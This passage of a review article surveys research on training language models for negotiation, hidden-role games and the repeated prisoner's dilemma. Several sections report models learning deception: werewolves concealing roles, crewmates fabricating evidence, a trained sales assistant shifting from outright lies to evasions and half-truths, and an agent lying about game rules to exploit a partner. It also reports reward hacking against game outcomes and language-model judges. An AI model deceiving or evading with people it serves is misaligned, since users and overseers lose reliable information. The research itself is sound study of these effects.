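| Poker, moving second | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 |
| Poker, moving first | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 |

This test is similar to replacing "books" with "hats" in a negotiator's stated belief. The agent's results changed with its belief, so the belief affected its play. In three of the four roles, the agent's own beliefs gave it between 70% and 80% of the gain from replacing a random belief with the true one. As a seller it got only about a quarter of that gain, and it did nearly as well with a random belief. Perhaps a seller who simply holds out for a good price doesn't need to know much about the buyer.

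These opponents were all the same 3-billion-parameter model with different prompts or training, and the agent's prompt listed their possible styles. Choosing from three or four descriptions is much easier than working out what an unfamiliar person wants.

### Infer, act, anticipate

Hua and colleagues tested a similar idea in four of their negotiation games. At each turn, the model states what the other side wants (infer), makes its move (act) and predicts the reply (anticipate).

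Prompting the untrained 4-billion-parameter model to follow this sequence lowered its average score from 0.454 to 0.353 and its Job Interview score from 0.476 to 0.221. The model inferred the other side's preferences correctly 62% of the time but predicted the next move correctly only 54% of the time.

The researchers then had GPT-5.2 write examples of the full sequence and fine-tuned the small model to imitate them. This raised the average to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for a model that imitated only the actions. A single model trained on all four games also did better with the full sequence (0.525 against 0.495). As in *EpiAgent*, writing about the other side helped only after the model was trained to do it.

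More than half of the gain from 0.500 to 0.546 came from Craigslist, where the score rose from 0.445 to 0.552. The gains in the other three games were between 0.016 and 0.040.

Hua and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting the next move negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences had little relation to the score. This makes some sense, since a buyer who knows that the seller wants more money still has to predict whether the seller will walk away from an offer of $150.

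I would be wary of concluding that preferences don't matter, though.

Accuracy at predicting the other player's preferences started at 62% and ended between 63% and 71%, while accuracy at predicting the next move rose by around 30 points. Because accuracy about preferences varied so little between models, it can't explain much of the difference in their scores, even if every model relies on predicting preferences.

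A model can also negotiate well without writing about the other side. The specialists that Hua and colleagues trained on outcomes averaged 0.584 on the same four games, more than the model that imitated the full sequence. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to anticipate replies without writing them down, or to make moves that work whatever the other side is thinking.

### When the outcome depends on what the other side knows

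These explanations are easier to tell apart with a task that nobody can do well without tracking the other side's beliefs. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a task of this kind, in which an attacker tries to learn a secret, exactly where someone called Diana works. A defender tries to make the attacker leave believing a wrong answer.

The defender's task is difficult because the attacker may already know part of the truth, and the defender isn't told which part. If the attacker knows that Diana is in the Operations division, it will catch a defender who places her in a different division, but it may believe one who names the wrong department within Operations. Before each reply, the defender writes down what it thinks the attacker knows, so the researchers can check its beliefs.

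They trained Qwen3-14B as the defender with a variant of GRPO. One version earned a reward only for fooling the attacker, another only for correctly estimating what the attacker knew at the start, and a third for both. The attacker was a fixed Gemini 3 Flash model working from a prompt, so this was not self-play. The second column covers only the harder cases, in which the attacker knew something at the start:

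| Defender | Fooled the attacker | Estimated its knowledge correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| Rewarded for fooling | 34.4% | 49.0% |
| Rewarded for correct estimates | 40.6% | 53.3% |
| Rewarded for both | 42.4% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompt only | 34.4% | 48.9% |

Rewarding only the fooling improved the defender's estimates by 13 points, about three-quarters of the gain from rewarding the estimates directly. So an outcome reward can teach a model to represent the other side when success depends on it. The learners in Weis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma similarly had to infer from the moves who they were facing.

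The prompt probably helped, because it told every defender in the table to write down the attacker's beliefs and use them. Reinforcement learning only had to make that step more accurate. The trained defenders also learned to ask questions that revealed what the attacker knew, so some of the improvement may come from gathering better evidence rather than reasoning better about the same evidence. Gathering evidence this way is also a useful social skill.

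Fine-tuning a defender to imitate its own successful conversations didn't work. In the harder cases, the fine-tuned defender fooled the attacker 12.5% of the time, slightly less often than the untrained defender.

Xiao and colleagues next changed the attacker's prompt to create three attackers the defenders hadn't encountered. One asked the same thing from several angles, one was told the tricks a defender might use, and one claimed to have more information than it had. Averaged over these three, the defender rewarded only for fooling the attacker succeeded in 40% of the harder cases, compared with about 35% for the other two trained defenders and 17% for the untrained one. With roughly 100 conversations per attacker, the gap between 40% and 35% could easily be chance, but there is no sign that rewarding beliefs as well helps the skill transfer better to new attackers. All three new attackers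 also used the same Gemini model as the original.

### Learning a partner's thoughts

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2VEC*, went to the other extreme and trained a model to predict its partner with no reward for the outcome at all. They used Qwen3-8B in self-play. While one copy reasons about its next move, the researchers record ten of its hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The other copy can't see this reasoning. It has to produce ten matching lists from its own view of the game, and training reduces the loss

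L = 1 − (1/10) Σ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ)

where zₖ is the partner's k-th hidden state and ẑₖ is the prediction. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. When the trained model plays, it first produces its ten predictions and then reasons and acts with them in its context.

The researchers tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must avoid getting in each other's way. Training raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. This was about half the gain seen when an untrained agent was told its partner's next action and intention, which brought the score to 117.7. A model trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words scored only 97.6. Sivakumaran and colleagues think this is because a sentence commits the model to one guess, while hidden states can represent several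 possibilities at once.

The method also helped in other games. In a six-party negotiation, the share of games ending in a deal rose from 62% to 71%, and the agent's own score rose from 59.2 to 65.6. In Hanabi, the score rose from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25.

The gains in Overcooked persisted when the partner changed. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that had no part in the training, the trained agent's team scored 17 points more on average than the untrained agent's. With Gemma 4, the difference was 8 points. Perhaps the game offers so few sensible next moves that learning to predict one competent partner helps with others.

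The trained model also got better at answering questions about its partner. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 62% on what the partner was trying to do, from 55% to 64% on the partner's next action, and from 42% to 52% on what the partner thought the model itself was doing. Random guessing would give 17%. Unlike the false-belief training, this training improved both the model's answers about a partner and its play with one. The comparison did not include a model trained on the game's score, so it doesn't show that predicting the partner works better than an outcome reward.

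### Thinking one step too far

Predicting a partner gets harder when the partner is making predictions too. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which two agents each choose A or B and earn 5 points only if they choose differently. The agents are copies of Llama-3.3-70B with no extra training, and they start with the same choice.

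An agent that doesn't think about its partner switches after a failure. An agent that thinks one step ahead expects its partner to switch, so it stays. Two agents fail again if both switch or both stay, and succeed if only one switches. Over 15 rounds, pairs in which only one agent switched earned the full 75 points, and the other pairs earned none. An agent that thinks two steps ahead expects its partner to stay, so it switches, just like one that doesn't think about its partner.

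The same thing happened in a version of Overcooked. Matched pairs delivered a soup in 44 to 51 steps on average, while mismatched pairs took 84 to 100, with 100 counting as a failure.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates how many steps ahead its partner is thinking. It predicts the partner's next move at each of three depths and uses the depth that has been right most often. This agent scored at least 70 points with every partner whose depth was fixed. Two of these agents playing each other scored nothing, because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way. When the agents instead chose a depth at random, favoring those that had predicted well, they scored 68.

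Depth matters less when there are more ways to succeed. With three options instead of two and more randomness in the model's choices, mismatched pairs that remembered only the last round earned 41 to 66 points.

Self-play starts with copies of a model, and in the two-option game, copies that reason to the same depth are mismatched. Training them together could teach them a convention for coordinating, such as the first player always choosing A, but an unfamiliar partner wouldn't know it.

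## Group conversation and hidden-role games

Most of the agents discussed so far dealt with one partner at a time. In a group, each speaker addresses several listeners who know and want different things, and a team can win even if one of its members played badly. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, some players also lie about which side they are on. Researchers like these games because the rules determine the winner, so nobody has to grade the conversation.

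### One model in every seat

Jiang and colleagues call their system OMAR, short for "One Model, All Roles". At each turn, the model writes every participant's reply at the same time, using a different role description for each. Participants therefore can't react to each other's remarks until the next turn, unlike people in a real discussion.

At the end, each participant gets a score, which the training algorithm divides among that participant's turns. Suppose a participant speaks three times and scores 10. Credit shrinks by a tenth for each turn further from the end, so the three turns start with 8.1, 9 and 10. In a simplified version of the method, the algorithm subtracts the score it predicted at each point. If it predicted 6, 9 and 9, the turns get advantages of 2.1, 0 and 1, so the opening turn gets the most credit. The algorithm then divides the 2.1 among the words of that turn.

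### A language model as judge

In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created role-plays in which two characters each have a private goal. One might want to sell a chair for $90 while the other hopes to buy it for $80. A judge then scores each character on seven qualities, including whether it reached its goal, how believable it was and how it affected the relationship.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,200 of these role-plays. GPT-5 scored both characters after each conversation, and each character's total score was its reward. Two characters with opposed goals can't both keep scoring higher, so the researchers tested the trained model in 100 conversations with the untrained one. They did the same with a model trained by an earlier method, SOTOPIA-RL.

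OMAR did better than both the untrained model and SOTOPIA-RL on the qualities used as reward, by margins that Jiang and colleagues call moderate but consistent. The gains were larger on five qualities that were not part of the reward: persuasion, making commitments, empathy, looking for mutual benefit and, most notably, seeking compromise. In one example, a character who wants fried chicken suggests having it tonight and promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow.

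Nobody has to keep that promise, because the role-play ends before the next day. Compromise is also not always a sign of skill. When Zhou and colleagues paired people with GPT-4 in the 20 hardest scenarios, people averaged 5.95 out of 10 for reaching their goals and GPT-4 averaged 4.85. GPT-4 tended to suggest a compromise, while people held out for what they wanted.

A version of GPT-5 also judged the final tests. The trained model may have learned what GPT-5 rewards rather than how to deal with other people, and a test with the same judge can't distinguish the two. Testing new qualities with the same judge doesn't solve this. Model judges are also better at judging some qualities than others. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores for models correlated with people's scores at 0.71 for reaching the goal, but only 0.45 for believability and 0.33 for gaining knowledge.

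The work on SOTOPIA-RL gives some idea of how much this matters, because its authors also asked people to rate the results. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate how much each remark contributed to the outcome. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on these ratings. The table compares GPT-4o's scores for reaching the goal with people's scores:

| Training method | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
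| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating well-rated conversations | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters also found that reinforcement learning helped, but they scored the total improvement at 0.48 points, about half of GPT-4o's 0.97. The last step, which added relationship and knowledge to the reward, raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 points and the human raters' scores by 0.09.

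Yu and colleagues argue that their model did not hack the reward, because it also improved with five different partners and five different judges. This makes it unlikely that the model only exploited one judge's quirks, but it could still have exploited preferences that language models share and people don't. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already found in *SOTOPIA-π* that language-model judges overrate agents trained specifically for social interaction.

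Yu and colleagues also show that results depend on how credit is divided among the remarks in a conversation. A model that only imitated GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76. Giving every remark the full final score lowered this to 5.61, while rating each remark's contribution to the goal raised it to 7.21. The ratings helped only when GPT-4o could see how the conversation ended; otherwise, the full method scored 6.69.

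### Werewolves that survived

Jiang and colleagues next trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf, another name for Mafia. The werewolves are the hidden killers and know one another. Some villagers have special powers, such as the Seer, who can check one player's role each night. Each player earned 1 if their side won and 0 if it lost, with a quarter deducted for players who left the game early.

The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Jiang and colleagues don't give a matching figure for villagers, so the result is more informative about concealing the werewolf role than about detecting werewolves.

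They also counted how often the trained players showed certain behaviours:

| Behaviour | Survivors | Eliminated players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Werewolf hides its identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolf manipulates the vote | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolf helps another werewolf | 41% | 32% |
| Villager protects a player with special powers | 32% | 14% |
| Villager recognises deception | 51% | 34% |

Jiang and colleagues present these behaviours as emerging in training. But both columns of the table describe the trained model, so they can't show what training changed. The untrained model might have hidden its identity just as often.

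The table doesn't even show that the behaviours helped players survive. Survivors have more turns to do these things, and a werewolf that the Seer has exposed can hardly hide its identity. To find out what training changed, researchers would have to compare the model before and after training, in the same roles and at the same stage of the game.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that rich social intelligence can emerge without human supervision. No person graded the conversations, but the Werewolf model first learned to imitate human experts. The experts' games came from *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for which 17 experienced players recorded 331 games and wrote down the reasons for their decisions.

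During training, GPT-5 also checked that each turn sounded natural for a player, contained some reasoning, had the right format and avoided common faults such as repeating the game's instructions or mixing languages. A turn that failed earned no reward, even if the player won the game. Rewards in Werewolf therefore also depended partly on GPT-5's judgment, although the game's rules decided who won.

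Jiang and colleagues added this filter because of reward hacking. One side always wins at Werewolf, however badly both sides play, so training can reward nonsense whenever the winners produce it. They also stopped training when too many turns failed the check. They write that without the imitation stage, the filter and early stopping, training failed easily and produced little of value. They show that self-play can improve a model that has already learned to imitate human play, as long as something else keeps its conversation sensible.

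Ye and colleagues used the same human games to train their own players, and compared self-play with training against a mixed pool of opponents. Both versions started from the same 14-billion-parameter imitator and learned from 20,000 examples. The self-play version won 62% of games against the imitator, compared with 52% for the mixed-pool version. Against GPT-4o, the self-play version won 44% and the mixed-pool version won 63%. This fits the worry that self-play teaches a model to beat copies of itself. However, GPT-4o was part of the mixed pool, so the comparison doesn't show that variety helps against unfamiliar opponents.

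### Rewards for listening and speaking

Hidden-role players can also be trained without human games. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a simplified version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. In each discussion, every player speaks twice before the vote. Before and after every message, the software also prompts each crewmate to say whom it would vote for, and these answers are used in training.

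The first trains listening. If a crewmate gives the true impostor a probability p, its loss is −log p, so it does better by putting more probability on the right player. The second trains speaking. The reward for a message is

r = B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give the true impostor. Suppose three crewmates start at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a message moves the first two to 0.5 and 0.6. B rises from 1.0 to 1.6, and the speaker earns 0.6. The impostor's speaking reward has the opposite sign.

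Untrained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters won less than 20% of their games as crewmates. Reinforcement learning on wins alone raised the smaller model's win rate, but it still voted more or less at random. Even a model that could already identify impostors soon lost that ability. Adding the listening and speaking rewards doubled the model's win rate compared with reinforcement learning alone.

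Listening accounted for most of that gain, and the speaking reward added relatively little. This matters for how much the model learned from the other players, because the listening stage gives the model the impostor's identity. This stage resembles the training on false-belief questions, except that the right answer also helps the model win.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors to beat these crewmates, and crewmates to beat the new impostors. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, so they hadn't just learned to exploit a weak impostor.

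When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes settled on saying nothing during the discussion and voting out the only player who spoke, the impostor. This won nearly every game, but it would fail against an impostor who kept quiet, or with a crewmate from another training run who spoke. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed. They also had to penalise the models for straying too far from ordinary text, because otherwise the discussions soon turned into random words.

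### Is winning enough?

Sarkar and colleagues' results suggest that a win or loss is too vague a training signal. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) came to the same conclusion in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They trained one player at a time in six hidden-role games, rewarded it only for winning, and found few lasting gains. In Werewolf, the win rate reached about 88% during training and then fell to 38%.

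Rewards for identifying roles and for moving votes worked much better. In nine-player Werewolf, the villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. In a test against new opponents, with nine models playing the werewolves, the trained villagers won between 72% and 96% of their games.

Yet He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, got good results from wins and losses almost alone, with only a small penalty for malformed moves. They trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, including Werewolf, and tested it on three others. In each game, a majority tries to find one or two hidden players. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. During reinforcement learning it then controlled one player, with frozen copies of the imitator as teammates and a fixed opponent, Gemma-3-27B.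 These are its win rates against Gemma:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Training games | New games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With strategy notes by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

The imitation stage may explain why a reward for winning was enough to train the model here. The researchers also had the model play each starting position eight times and compared the results, so that it wasn't rewarded just for getting an easy role.

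The gain on the new games is less certain than it looks in the table, because 54.4% is the best result from one run. A second run reached 51.4% and then fell to 38.1%, slightly below the imitator. Ten more runs with half as many games per training step averaged 45.8%, and all ended above the imitator. When the main run was trained for 240 steps instead of 180, its score rose to 85.6% on the training games but fell to 44.7% on the new ones. In one new game, a player that had to guess a secret animal said it needed to eat some cheese and then guessed "moo".

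He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model learning to play both sides. After 40 steps it won 68.6% of the training games against Gemma, which it had never played, while the model that trained against Gemma had reached 68.1%. So the early gains didn't depend on the training opponent. At around step 90, self-play collapsed into endless text, while all twelve runs against the fixed opponent finished normally.

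Against Gemma, players on the majority side learned to vote together and for the right person. Their share of votes for a hidden player rose from 63% to 82% in the training games and from 47% to 64% in the new ones. The game records who voted for whom, so measuring this required no model judge.

Some of this coordination was copying. After 120 steps of reinforcement learning, about half of the model's speeches nearly repeated an earlier one, up from 19% before. In one game, the Seer accused two players of trying to get Shirley killed. The other villagers, including Shirley, repeated the speech word for word, so Shirley referred to herself by name. They voted out a werewolf and won. The trained model played every member of its team in these tests, so it isn't clear whether its way of coordinating would work with unfamiliar teammates.

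### What the liars learned

He and colleagues' results look quite different when the two sides are separated. Qwen3.8-27B was an opponent that the model had never trained with:

| Side and opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8 | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden players, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
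| Hidden players, against Qwen3.8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Learning to find hidden players helped the model just as much against the new opponent, but learning to hide did not help. This may be because a good lie depends on what a particular listener will believe, while liars can be caught by their votes and contradictions in much the same way whoever they are. OMAR's werewolves might have the same weakness, since they learned by deceiving copies of themselves.

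The evidence on this point is mixed. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents optimised only to win drifted towards deception, and that their deceptive strategies carried over to new situations more easily than honest ones. A larger, 72-billion-parameter version of Ye and colleagues' model won seven of ten games as werewolves against experienced human villagers. Training with a mixed pool of opponents may have helped, but ten games are too few to tell.

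Reinforcement learning also changed how He and colleagues' model lied. Hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 34% of their speeches, up from 22% after imitation training, while statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. An accusation is safer than a false statement about the game because the other players can't check it against the record.

The model did something similar outside the games. He and colleagues tested it in conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. From the end of the imitation stage to the end of reinforcement learning, the share of conversations with outright lies fell from 47% to 31%. But the share with evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly. Counting only false statements would have made the model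 seem more honest.

Training the honest players can also teach lying. In Sarkar and colleagues' study, the crewmates often made up evidence against the impostor. Their speaking reward depended on whether a message moved suspicion towards the impostor, regardless of whether it was true. The impostors learned to accuse others in the same style, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them.

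When researchers reward deception directly, models can learn it quickly. Zhang and colleagues trained five models to play the Minion, a player in a shorter version of Werewolf who knows who the werewolf is and tries to protect it. The Minion earned a reward for drawing votes to a player it chose, other than the werewolf. The share of votes going to that player rose by 2 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. For the model that improved most, the werewolf side's win rate rose by 48 points.

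It may be possible to reduce such habits afterwards. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested two methods for making models more honest, both developed for other settings, in a new game that tempts players to deceive. Both methods reduced deception. One of them shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, and stronger shifts reduced deception more.

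## Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In hidden-role games, one side wins only if the other loses, so players have little reason to be honest with their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can gain if neither takes advantage of the other. Agents trained on it with ordinary reinforcement learning usually learn to take advantage of the other player.

### Why learners stop cooperating

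Weis and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 1 and 1 | −1 and 2 |
| Player defects | 2 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, whatever the partner does. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, but when both defect, each gets 0 points instead of the 1 they would get if both cooperated.

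Repeating the game can change this. Suppose your partner cooperates with probability p if you cooperated in the last round, and with probability q if you defected. Cooperating earns you 1 point less now and 2(p − q) more points on average in the next round, so it raises your average total if p − q is above 1/2. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, has p = 1 and q = 0. Players also have to expect another round, and against tit-for-tat with these payoffs, the chance of one has to be above one half. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives the general result that mutual cooperation can be the best strategy for patient players in a game with no known end.

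Agents that learn independently tend to miss this opportunity. Early in training, a partner's moves are close to random, so p and q are about equal. Defecting then earns 1 point more per round, and both agents learn to defect. Once each defects regardless of what the other does, neither gains by cooperating alone.

When agents are trained independently, each treats the other as a fixed part of the game, even though the other is learning from its moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how researchers dropped that assumption in 2018 with LOLA, a method in which an agent considers how its actions will change its opponent's next policy update. Independently trained agents kept defecting, but the LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, which surprised the researchers.

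### Extortion

An agent that can influence how others adapt can also use that influence selfishly. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described "extortion" strategies, which make cooperation the partner's best reply but give most of the gain to the player using them.

Suppose an extorter cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. Here p − q = 0.8, so the partner does best by always cooperating. It then earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 points a round, while the extorter earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A partner that never cooperates gets 0. In the long run this extorter earns twice as much as its partner, however often the partner cooperates.

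Extortion works on a partner that cares only about its own points, but people are less willing to go along with it. *SODE* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people adjusted their behaviour when a partner extorted them but kept cooperating with a generous one.

When two of these extorters meet, each reciprocates only 80% of the other's cooperation, so cooperation soon stops. But each still makes cooperation worthwhile for the other, because a player gives up 1 point and gets back 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for each extra act of cooperation. Two extorters that keep learning can therefore push each other towards full cooperation.

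### Half the games against random strategies

Weis and colleagues at Google tested whether this could happen without a special mechanism like LOLA's. They used the mixed pool described earlier, in which an agent isn't told whether its opponent is another learner or a random fixed strategy. Each game lasts 100 rounds.

They tried two learning algorithms. One was a standard policy-gradient method called A2C. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next move, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and then chooses action a with probability

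π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) × exp(0.01 × Q(a))

where x is the game so far, p is the network's own prediction of what the agent will do and Q is the simulated score. If defecting scores 10 points more than cooperating, the odds of defecting rise by about a tenth. The researchers retrain the network on the new games and repeat the process for 30 phases, so these small changes add up.

With both algorithms, the learners ended up cooperating with each other. They can't have learned this directly from the fixed strategies, because most random strategies don't reward cooperation enough. If p and q are random, p − q is above 1/2 only one time in eight, though this is a rough guide because the fixed strategies also respond to their own last move. Partway through training, the learners mostly defected against fixed partners that didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

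The researchers then removed one part of the setup at a time. In one version, they told the agent at the start of each game whether it faced a learner or a fixed strategy, and gave it the fixed strategy's probabilities. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

More information led to a worse result because an agent that knows it is facing another learner can treat those games separately. What it learns about adapting to fixed strategies then no longer affects how it plays against other learners, so another learner has nothing to gain by trying to influence it.

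### From adapting to cooperating

Weis and colleagues explain the result as a chain of three effects, and ran a separate experiment on each:

1. Variety teaches adaptation. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. When it met a particular strategy, it found the best reply within the game, with no change to its weights.
2. Adaptation invites extortion. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make it cooperate on unfair terms.
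3. Extortion turns into cooperation. They let two of the extorters train against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during the game, and training then reinforced the change.

All three effects operate at once in the mixed pool. Partway through training, two learners tried to extort each other in the early rounds, then cooperated more as the game went on.

The evidence for this chain is stronger for PPI than for A2C. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25 points a round, against 0.9 for the PPI extorter, but it played irregularly, and the researchers suspect that it had found a more complicated strategy than extortion. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection.

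The experiment that removed the fixed strategies is also harder to interpret for PPI, because the researchers had to change PPI's initial training data too. A2C used no initial training data and its agents still ended up defecting, so the conclusion probably holds.

Weis and colleagues trained an exploiter against the agent that had played only against fixed strategies, but not against the agents that had learned to cooperate in a mixed pool. It's therefore unclear whether that cooperation would survive a new partner trained to exploit it.

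### Would it work for language models?

The agents in this experiment were small recurrent networks, trained from scratch on a game with two actions. VentureBeat wrongly described them as large language models. Weis and colleagues suggest that the result should extend to such models, because these already adapt to the contents of a conversation and were trained on varied text. Alexander Meulemans, a co-author, told VentureBeat that developers could use GRPO and a pool of partners with different prompts, weights or policies. The extension to language models is a reasonable conjecture, but the paper doesn't test it.

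Language models seem to have the first ability in the chain without any training on the game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) entered them in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies and responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in long games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven language models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 21% when it saw the last 80. (This group is separate from those behind SPIRAL and the Amazon buyer.)

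The problem was the history's content, not just its length. Cooperation largely recovered when the researchers replaced the history with invented rounds of cooperation of the same length. A single defection probably leads to retaliation, and both then stay in the models' prompts for many rounds. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training, the stage that follows learning to predict text, makes this problem worse.

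Trying to infer a partner's intentions can have a similar effect. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), agents sometimes make a move by accident. If both agents infer intentions, one may mistake an accident for hostility and retaliate. The other then correctly concludes that the retaliation was hostile, and cooperation can break down permanently. The damage is temporary when the partner plays tit-for-tat, which doesn't form beliefs about the other agent.

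Liu and colleagues reversed the decline by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. The examples came from one game, but with 80 visible rounds the model cooperated more in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. A model that always cooperates does well with a copy of itself, but a defector could exploit it.

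Some larger models protect themselves against defectors without extra training. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated with each other when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. When any of them played an 8-billion-parameter model that usually defected, both sides ended up defecting.

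### Reinforcement learning makes language models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models, which often start out cooperative, stay that way when they train together. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families through self-play with a version of GRPO, and rewarded each player only for its own points.

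One of their three games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't simply recall the famous game. Another, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points, while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then says how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their demands.

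If both players always demand everything, each gets five coins a round and averages 5 × 5.5 = 27.5 points. If they are honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50, because each player gets 100 points half the time. But this takes trust, since the player with the losing hand gets nothing that round.

Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

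### Building in reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with a method called Advantage Alignment, which is much cheaper than LOLA for large models. It changes the credit that a move gets in training to

credit = A + βγ × A′ × S

where A is the agent's own advantage and A′ is its partner's. S is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is a discount slightly below 1.

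Suppose a cooperative move has A = −1 and A′ = +2, and βγ = 1. If the agent has done well so far, with S = +2, the move gets a credit of −1 + 4 = +3 and becomes more likely. If the agent has done badly, with S = −2, the credit is −1 − 4 = −5 and the move becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to help a partner that has treated it well and to punish one that hasn't.

The researchers compared this agent with one that trained only on its own points (greedy) and one that trained on both players' points added together (cooperator). These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

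| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The greedy agent takes most of the points from the cooperator but gains little from the Advantage Alignment agent, which does almost as well against the greedy agent as another greedy agent would. The Advantage Alignment agent also exploits the cooperator somewhat, so it isn't entirely fair.

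Two of the eight training runs failed and ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 when playing against themselves, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum. The method also failed in all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, which began to produce malformed text.

This is good evidence that multi-agent training can teach a language model to reciprocate, but every run without the extra term became greedy, even though the agent still played half its games against earlier versions of itself. Those earlier versions were probably much less varied than the random strategies at Google, so these runs don't refute the idea of a mixed pool.

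In the prisoner's dilemma, a prompt can achieve much the same thing as training. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it largely did. Similar prompts failed to produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where it is harder to tell what counts as defecting.

### Partners that learn to exploit

A greedy partner that never changes is a fairly easy test, so Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them, rewarding the new agents only for their own points. The new agents learned to cooperate because that was the best reply to a partner that punishes greed.

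GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training, did worse. Within about 50 training steps, a newcomer began to exploit it by lying about the rules. When the newcomer had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, the newcomer would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. The researchers had set it to reason only briefly, and it used that reasoning for arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended the same way.

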